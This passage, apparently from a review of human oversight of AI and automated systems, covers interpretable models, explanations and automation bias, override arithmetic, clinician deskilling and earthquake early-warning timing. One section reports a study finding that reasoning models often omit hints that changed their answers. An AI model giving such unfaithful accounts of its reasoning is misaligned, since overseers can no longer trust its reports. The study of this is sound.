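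The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the rise was legitimate because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But the nurses noticed a problem because the number of alerts increased. If it had stayed the same while more alerts went to the wrong patients, the ward would have looked normal. Staff can detect that kind of decline only by regularly comparing alerts with diagnoses.

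### Readable models or explanations afterwards

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should use models people can understand whenever the stakes are high. An explanation added afterwards is in effect a second, simpler model that approximates the original. If the two agreed in every case, the simpler model could replace the original. If they agree in 90% of cases, the explanation misdescribes the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

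An explanation of a model's prediction can omit how the inputs interact. SHAP, a popular method of explanation, divides a prediction among the inputs by adding them in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 5% with neither fever nor low blood pressure, 9% with fever alone, 13% with low blood pressure alone and 25% with both. Fever adds 4 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its share is 8. Low blood pressure adds 8 or 16, so its share is 12. The shares add up to the 20-point rise, but the figure of 8 doesn't show that fever adds either 4 points or 12, depending on whether the patient also has low blood pressure.

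People can also spot a misleading pattern in a readable model before anyone acts on it. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model of deaths from pneumonia in which having asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthmatic patients in the data had in fact died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The model showed the effect of each input separately, so doctors could find the term for asthma and correct it.

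Rudin also argued that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. A few rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did.

The case for opaque models is stronger when the inputs are images, sound or raw seismograms, where a single pixel or sample means little and hand-picked measurements throw information away. The AI weather models that now rival physics-based ones are of this kind, though they compare less well on record extremes. If an opaque model caught 95 strokes in 100 and a readable one caught 90, insisting on the readable one would leave five more patients untreated. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how large the accuracy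 gap is in a particular task.

In *Breaking the Black Box*, Sreenath, Gatti and Jehel (2025) claim to have built a neural network for seismology whose predictions can be explained. It predicts how strongly the ground will shake at a site, which engineers need to know when they design buildings. An ordinary network mixes its inputs together in layer after layer. This one processes inputs such as magnitude, distance and soil stiffness separately and then adds up the results, so an engineer can see exactly what each input contributes.

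Sreenath and colleagues report that the model accounts for 88% of the variation in 20,998 records from 962 earthquakes, and that it performs comparably to established models. This gives Rudin only limited support, because the established models are equations that engineers can already read, and matching them does not show that a readable network is as accurate as an opaque one. The 88% is also limited evidence of accuracy. The records run from magnitude 3.3 to 7.9 and from the edge of the fault to 300 kilometres away, and any model that captures the effects of size and distance will account for much of that variation. The reported total scatter is 0.68 to 0.89 in natural-logarithm units, which means that actual shaking often differs from the prediction by a factor of two or more.

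They also left out several known effects. They had too few records to model how a rupture focuses shaking in the direction it travels, and including the changed response of soil under strong shaking would have required a second model. A fairer test of the claim would compare the network with an opaque one trained on the same records, using large earthquakes that were not in those records.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

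An explanation is useful to a reviewer if it helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were favourable and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

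Faulty AI advice can mislead doctors, even when it comes with an explanation. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. They were right 73% of the time without AI advice, and advice from deliberately biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images highlighting what the models had relied on, some of it plainly irrelevant, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

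In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations again increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A fluent explanation mostly makes an answer sound better unless it comes with something the reader can check, such as a source or a contradiction.

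In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared 37 user studies, some of which found strong automation bias while others found little or none. They attribute the disagreement to vague task descriptions and too few tests with the systems' intended users. They also say that specialists depend less on explanations of single outputs, because they can often decide from the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall. An experiment on volunteers judging beer reviews may therefore be a poor guide to how a seismologist on duty would behave.

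An explanation also cannot help with something the system never mentions. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four language models reported the emergency almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The cases were artificial, other language models did the scoring, and newer systems may do better. Still, a doctor could have checked every sentence about the nodule and found nothing wrong. In a smaller trial with 24 cases, a second AI process with open-ended instructions recovered every missing finding.

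Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text may not describe what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may be out of date, but they are low enough that a reviewer should not take a sensible-looking chain of reasoning as proof that nothing else influenced the answer.

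### Checking a forecast against its record

Even without an explanation, people can check an opaque model's forecasts by comparing past ones with what happened. Suppose such a model estimates each day how likely a river is to flood a road, and the road authority keeps 1,000 of its forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Floods expected | Floods observed | Usual range if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
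| 5% | 600 | 30 | 33 | 20–40 |
| 20% | 250 | 50 | 48 | 38–62 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 38 | 40–60 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 27 | 35–45 |

The expected number of floods is the number of forecasts, n, times the stated probability, p. The usual range extends about two standard deviations either side of that number, where one standard deviation is √(n × p × (1 − p)). In the bottom row, one standard deviation is √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.8 floods. These ranges assume that days are independent, but one wet week can cause several floods, so the real ranges are somewhat wider.

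The model's low forecasts are reliable, but its high ones are too high. When the model forecast an 80% chance of flooding, the road flooded 54% of the time. If closing the road does 70% as much harm as it would prevent in a flood, the authority should close it when the true chance of flooding is 80%, but not when it is 54%. The authority can correct the forecasts without knowing why they are too high. If it draws up a new table of forecasts and outcomes every season, it may also catch a decline in accuracy that would otherwise go unnoticed.

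A fair record includes only forecasts made while the decision was still open, as the fall in AUC from 0.87 to 0.47 in the Epic case shows. The forecast also must not influence whether a case counts as an event. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the second model's accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced it. A road authority does not have this problem because its forecasts do not affect the river.

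Rare disasters provide too few cases for such a table. Suppose a model gives a stretch of coast a 1% chance of a destructive tsunami each year. The chance of seeing none in 50 years is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) if the model is right, and still 22% if the true risk is three times as high. Fifty years without a tsunami are therefore weak evidence for or against the model's estimate. Telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk would take around 400 years, over which one would expect four tsunamis at the lower risk and eight at the higher.

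Pooling records from similar places helps somewhat. A hundred similar coasts provide 5,000 years of records in half a century, but the pooled record can look accurate even if the model overestimates the danger on some coasts and underestimates it on others. One large tsunami may also strike several coasts at once, so their records are not independent. Seismologists can also test a model on small earthquakes, which are common. But Sreenath and colleagues note that learned ground-motion models do poorly at magnitudes and distances outside their data, so a good record at magnitude 4.5 is weak evidence of accuracy at magnitude 8. A readable model has its clearest advantage here, because a seismologist can at least check that its predicted shaking grows with magnitude and fades with distance. Neither kind of model yet has a record that can show whether it predicts the right amount of shaking for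 the largest earthquakes.

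## How often do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A table of forecasts and outcomes shows how often a model is wrong. To know whether human review helps, an organisation also needs to know how many of those errors its reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they change to incorrect ones.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Let e be the share of a model's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review removes errors from e × h of all outputs and adds errors to (1 − e) × f of them, so it reduces the total number of errors only if e × h is greater than (1 − e) × f.

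Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the errors. If the reviewer also overrides 2% of the 980 correct outputs, that adds about 20 new errors, and the total rises from 20 to about 30. If the reviewer overrides only 0.5% of them, that adds about 5, and the total falls to about 15. A manager who counted only the errors caught could not tell these two reviewers apart, because each catches ten. At this catch rate, review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer overrides less than about 1% of the correct outputs.

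| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Share caught (h) | Correct outputs overridden (f) | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 2% | 100 | 16 | 116 |
| 20 | 50% | 2% | 10 | 19.6 | 29.6 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.5% | 10 | 4.9 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.5% | 1 | 5 | 6 |

As a model improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch but about as many correct outputs to spoil. A reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs (f = 2%) helps a great deal when the model makes 200 errors in 1,000 outputs, but does more harm than good when it makes only 20. A software upgrade can therefore make review harmful even though the reviewers work exactly as before.

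The condition holds exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. An organisation can check this from its log of overrides once the outcomes are known, without having to find the errors that nobody caught. When there are more than two possible answers, an override may replace one wrong answer with another, so h should count only the errors that the reviewer corrects.

The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. With 20 errors and an f of 2%, review is still worthwhile if each error caught would have done more than about twice as much harm as each error added. That may well be true if the model misses tsunamis and the reviewer adds false alarms.

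### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers, it kept 74, which described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and supplied 370 results. To compare tasks scored in different ways, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

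People working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A hospital that compares its doctors with and without an AI will therefore usually find a benefit, and may never learn that the AI alone would have done better.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54. One research team in the collection used the same kind of interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. People therefore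 spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they corrected for every 100 hotel reviews, and corrected 17 more than they spoiled for every 100 birds.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. The results fit this idea, but the researchers did not test it directly. If they are right, reviewers are least able to spot an AI's errors when it does the job better than they do, which makes the problem Bainbridge described more serious than it appears.

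The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations fell short by 0.27 on decisions, where people choose among fixed options, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing, though that gain could be due to chance. Issuing a warning is a decision. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does.

The average is an imperfect guide. Picking the better performer after an experiment favours whichever of the two was lucky, which sets the standard somewhat too high. An organisation has to choose before it knows who will do better. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and sampling error explained very little of that variation, so the average is of little use for predicting results in any single workplace.

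Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find, read and summarise the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The confidence intervals of the old and new shortfalls overlap, so the update does not show that combinations have become worse. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone.

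In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, an arrangement used in only three of the first collection's experiments. Explanations, which had made no significant difference in 2024, were now associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways as well. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. They left out rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so the update is at best indirect evidence about warning systems that run on hand-written rules.

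### Planting errors among the experts

A single score for people and AI together combines the AI errors that people catch with the correct outputs that they wrongly change. To separate the two, researchers have to plant wrong outputs and see whether people reject them. Researchers did this in mammography long before the current generation of AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) reports that, in work published in 2004, experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice from a detection system in 33% to 48% of cases.

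In the 2023 mammogram experiment mentioned earlier, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made up the AI's suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to make the supposed product seem reliable, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the radiologists' accuracy by experience. The last column below combines the two rates for a set with 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

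| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A reader who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The two less experienced groups did worse, and the very experienced readers did only slightly better. They corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions, about the same share as the reviewer in the 1,000-output example, but overrode 18% of the correct ones. If the model were wrong only 2% of the time, readers who corrected and overrode suggestions at the same rates would make more than 180 errors in 1,000 cases, compared with the model's 20.

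That result is unlikely in a real clinic. Some of those departures were ordinary disagreement, since two radiologists can reasonably put the same image in neighbouring categories, and radiologists would probably defer more to a tool that was rarely wrong. But the calculation shows why it's unsafe to judge reviewers only by the mistakes they catch.

More recently, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates in view. Comparing the two rounds makes it easier to see what the AI changed. The experts' results improved overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate about 7% of the time. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. These figures look much better than the mammogram results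 partly because they count only right answers that turned wrong, while the mammogram figures also include readers who would have been wrong without any help.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the AI's estimates shifted the experts' estimates. If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert's final answer is 50%, the expert has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. In their statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Averaging two independent estimates makes sense when they are about equally good, because their random errors partly cancel. But it is a poor way to catch a large error in one of them, because half of that error remains in the average.

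The experts had limited time for some of the images. Wrong advice did not overturn correct estimates more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger because the experts relied more on the AI. Other studies, however, have found that people rely on automation less when they are rushed.

Experience had an even clearer effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without an AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without the AI. Very experienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both times. Each group had so few readers that one unusually sceptical or trusting person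 could have changed the result considerably.

### When the AI stops working

A system can also get worse while people are using it. In a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI, and the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) said without being asked that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

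The physicians' review helped most when the AI had failed completely. At the start, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. At the end, the AI was always wrong, but the physicians rejected its answer often enough to be right 58% of the time and wrong 42%.

Many of the physicians evidently rejected wrong answers without concluding that the system had broken down. Rejecting a wrong answer helps one patient, but reporting a fault lets someone switch the system off, which protects later patients. Unlike the Michigan nurses, the physicians had no flood of alerts to suggest that something was wrong.

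One group of physicians in the heart-sound trial had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. This technique, known as cognitive forcing, should make people less likely to adopt the AI's answer. It did not improve performance, and in the final stage that group was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians in the trial, chance may explain some of that gap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial with medical students in which cognitive forcing also failed to reduce diagnostic errors.

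Some features of the trial made the physicians' task unusually hard. In the final stage, the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw, which might have confused them even without an AI. The trial also tested only one diagnostic skill, in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. But the AI failed far more abruptly than most real systems do, which should have made the failure easier to notice than a slow decline. If most physicians missed it, it would be optimistic to rely on staff to notice a model that loses a few percentage points of accuracy a year.

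### Are experts better than online volunteers?

Researchers often study reliance on AI with crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for money. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, and Ziadeh and Knoche note that they tend to interact with a system less, and for less time, than other users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort. A radiologist or a duty scientist has much more reason to make that effort than a worker who will never hear about the mistake again.

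Ziadeh and Knoche found only one study that compared experts directly with crowd workers, but other evidence also suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias. The results for mammograms and brain scans support this, and more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI in the tissue experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues' update found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were also less prone to automation bias than the general public.

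However, people who resist wrong advice may also resist correct advice. The cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice, and both they and the public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts tend to rely on AI too little and novices too much. Experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis.

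Expertise raises h, but f may remain high. Experts are clearly the better reviewers when a model is often wrong, because the extra errors they catch outweigh the correct answers they wrongly change. But if the model is wrong only once in a hundred or a thousand outputs, an expert who is slightly too confident can do more damage than a novice who approves everything.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

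People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. This is partly because an odd-looking output is less likely to be wrong when nearly all outputs are correct. Suppose half of a model's wrong outputs and 2% of its correct ones look odd to a reviewer. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, 100 wrong outputs and 16 correct ones look odd, so a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should override every odd-looking output. If only 20 are wrong, 10 wrong outputs and about 20 correct ones look odd. Each odd-looking output is then more likely to be right than wrong, so the same reviewer should accept it.

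That reviewer would go from catching half of the errors to catching none, with the same knowledge and diligence. But if a missed error does more than about twice as much harm as a wrong override, the reviewer should keep overriding, even though most of the overrides will be mistakes. Managers who criticise reviewers for every unnecessary override push them towards never overriding.

People seem to make a similar shift without doing any calculation. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling airport luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found the same pattern among professionals in 2013. They added mammograms with known results to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists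 missed about 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed about 12%.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military and concluded that automation bias and complacency both arise from how people divide their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their analysis indicates that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot else to think about. People also naturally check less when they rarely find errors. Someone who reviews 50 outputs a day from a model that errs once in 1,000 will see an error every 20 working days on average, and the checks in between will change nothing.

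Experiments with planted errors may make reviewers look better than they are in daily work, because the errors are much more frequent than those a reviewer meets when checking a good model. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and in the heart-sound trial the AI was right at most 90% of the time. But reviewers in daily work also have some advantages, such as colleagues to ask and responsibility for the result, so it's hard to say how far their detection rates would fall below the experimental ones.

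Measuring how often reviewers catch errors on the job takes a long time because the errors are rare. A model that is wrong 2% of the time makes about 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who catches half of all errors in the long run could catch anywhere from 6 to 14 of those 20, so the measured rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70% by chance.

### How skill fades

The catch rate may also fall over the years if reviewers stop doing the task themselves. Bainbridge made this argument about operators of automatic controllers in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An operator has to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than routine work does. But the controller now does the routine work that used to maintain the operator's skill.

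Bainbridge also pointed out that the loss of skill may take a generation to appear. Former manual operators supervised the automatic plants of her time, which she described as "riding on their skills" (quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026). Later operators who had never worked by hand could not be expected to have those skills. A good safety record in the first ten years after automation is therefore weak evidence about safety over the next thirty.

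The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors detect adenomas. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after that date. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

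The Hospitalist reports that after the AI arrived, the centres randomly assigned patients to colonoscopy with or without it. This allows a fair comparison between those two groups, but it can't show whether the doctors had changed since the earlier period. The comparison with the earlier period is observational, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections to it. Earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

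The decline was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. This surprised the researchers, who took it as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one period will often have a lower one in the next even if its doctors' skill hasn't changed.

A Norwegian trial tested more directly for a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3%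 afterwards. The difference between the inexperienced doctors' first and last rates was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

This result does not rule out a loss of skill among the experienced doctors, because the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring about training, but less so about a sudden breakdown, when people have to take over immediately.

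AI may also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. Colonoscopy AI may be a favourable case, however, because it marks a suspicious spot on the screen while the doctor keeps steering the camera and searching. A trainee has much less to practise when a system delivers a finished forecast.

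Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them. When an agent repeatedly asks its user to approve the next step, the user gradually stops reading what they approve. The user also has fewer occasions to look for evidence or work through a problem, and someone new to the work may never learn how. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals may make later models worse if developers train them on people's responses.

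Much of the evidence in this position paper shows people taking shortcuts. For instance, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A programmer who skips a check may still be able to do it, in which case more time or a better reason to look would solve the problem, but lost ability is harder to restore. To tell skipped checks from lost ability, researchers have to take the AI away and test what people can still do, as the colonoscopy studies did. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of weaker critical thinking after long use of AI, but little of that work tests experts on their own tasks.

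Scientists who issue earthquake and tsunami warnings get little practice with large events, even when they do everything by hand. They learn mostly from small and moderate earthquakes, which are common. If software takes over those routine cases, a duty scientist may have to judge a magnitude 8 earthquake without having worked through any smaller ones.

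## Where do people have a say when an earthquake warning takes seconds?

People decide a great deal about earthquake early warning, but they do so almost entirely before or after the earthquake. Once an earthquake has begun, software detects it, estimates how strongly the ground will shake, and alerts places that the shaking has not yet reached, without a duty scientist assessing the earthquake first.

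### From the first wave to the phone

An earthquake sends out P waves, which travel at about 6 kilometres a second and usually do little damage, and S waves, which travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second and carry most of the strong shaking. A message over a phone network travels far faster than either, so a sensor near the source can detect the P wave in time for a distant city to get an alert before the S wave arrives.

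The ShakeAlert warning system, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs with universities and private partners, covers California, Oregon and Washington. When the signal at a seismic station suddenly jumps, the station triggers. A program called EPIC then tries possible locations on a grid to find a single earthquake that would explain the triggers at several stations. It also filters out noise and waves from distant earthquakes, according to Douglas Given of the USGS. It estimates the magnitude from how far the ground moves in the first four or five seconds of the P wave.

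EPIC treats the earthquake as a point, but a large earthquake can break hundreds of kilometres of fault. A second program, FinDer, compares the pattern of shaking with precomputed templates to estimate the length and direction of the rupture. A third, GFAST-PGD, estimates the magnitude from satellite-positioning stations, which record how far the ground has moved. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the remaining steps. The Solution Aggregator combines the estimates, and eqInfo2GM turns the result into a map of expected shaking on the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale, where 3 is weak, 4 light, 5 moderate and 6 strong. The Decision Module publishes a message if the magnitude and shaking pass the alert threshold. Companies and agencies with a USGS licence then deliver alerts to phones or use the message to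 control machines.

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) has run a public warning system since 2007. Its main method for locating earthquakes, the Integrated Particle Filter (IPF), tests many possible sources against the signals from its stations, which helps it separate earthquakes that happen at the same time. Another method, Propagation of Local Undamped Motion (PLUM), takes the strongest shaking recorded within about 30 kilometres of a place and forecasts similar shaking there, adjusted for the local soil, without estimating a source. PLUM works well for very long ruptures, but S waves cross 30 kilometres in less than nine seconds, so it gives little warning.

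All these programs are automatic, but none is a learned model. Seismologists wrote the rules and formulas and fitted some of the numbers to past earthquakes. Learned models are common in research. For example, Huang, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on records from Taiwan and Japan to forecast shaking at many stations at once, including those the waves have not reached (*An Attention-based Framework with Multistation Information for Earthquake Early Warnings*, 2024).

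### What a ten-second check would cost

On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck near Willits, a town in northern California. ShakeAlert published its first message 5.5 seconds after the earthquake began, according to USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2026). If delivery to phones took another 5 seconds, people would receive the alert 10.5 seconds after the earthquake began. S waves travelling at 3.5 kilometres per second would reach a city 80 kilometres away after about 22.9 seconds, leaving people there about 12.4 seconds of warning. If a person had to check the message for 10 seconds before it went out, the warning would shrink to about 2.4 seconds.

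| Distance from the earthquake | S waves arrive after | Warning without a check | Warning after a 10-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km | 11.4 s | 0.9 s | None (9.1 s too late) |
| 80 km | 22.9 s | 12.4 s | 2.4 s |
| 120 km | 34.3 s | 23.8 s | 13.8 s |
| 160 km | 45.7 s | 35.2 s | 25.2 s |

McGuire and colleagues expect people to need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on. Most people in the city 80 kilometres away could do that in 12.4 seconds, but hardly anyone could in 2.4. The check would also widen the zone where alerts arrive after the S waves from a radius of about 37 kilometres to about 72, nearly quadrupling its area.

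The assumed delivery time is realistic for some phones and optimistic for others. Many people with an internet connection receive the message within a second, while the California app MyShake takes 2 to 5 seconds. In a 2019 test, Wireless Emergency Alerts, the government messages that American phones receive without an app, took from 4 seconds to tens of seconds.

The places with enough time for a person to check a warning are often those that need it least. Willits, 12 kilometres from the earthquake, had strong shaking and essentially no warning. Ukiah, at 24 kilometres, had moderate shaking about 2 seconds after the message left ShakeAlert, so an alert that took 5 seconds to deliver would have been too late. Santa Rosa, at 112 kilometres, had about 26 seconds but only light shaking. A much larger earthquake could shake Santa Rosa hard, but a reviewer would have only seconds to tell which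 kind was under way, using the same few readings as the software.

*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) concludes that neither scientists nor emergency managers have time to approve an alert. This rules out human approval for almost everyone close enough to be in danger. An earthquake far offshore can allow more time, but the first alert may also take longer. When a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck off Sanriku in northern Japan on 20 April 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its warning 19.8 seconds after it first detected the waves, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20* (2026). A ten-second check would have increased that delay to almost 30 seconds.

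### Estimates that change during the alert

ShakeAlert first put the Willits earthquake at magnitude 5.7. Its estimate peaked at 6.1 after 16.9 seconds, when the S waves had travelled about 59 kilometres, and fell to 5.8 in the final message after 31.4 seconds. The USGS catalogue gives 5.6, so the first estimate was the closest, although the final one used data from 200 stations.

A small error in the estimated magnitude can greatly change who receives an alert. At magnitude 5.0, Wireless Emergency Alerts reach people within about 25 kilometres of the estimated epicentre, and at 5.4 they reach people within 60, so an overestimate of 0.4 can make the alerted area nearly six times as large.

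A reviewer who saw the estimate climb from 5.7 to 6.1 might reasonably have thought that the earthquake was still growing, as happens in many large earthquakes. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, show that JMA's estimates for three large Japanese earthquakes, including the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011, rose as the ruptures grew. They assume that nobody can tell from the first moments how large an earthquake will become, because small and large ones begin in the same way. On that assumption, an early estimate mostly measures what has already broken.

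### Should the system wait?

Waiting lets the software measure more of the earthquake but leaves less time before the S waves arrive. In 2018, Minson and colleagues calculated how much warning a system could give if it had no delays and knew at every moment how large the earthquake had become. They measured shaking as a percentage of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. Light shaking starts at about 2%*g*, and very strong shaking at about 20%*g*.

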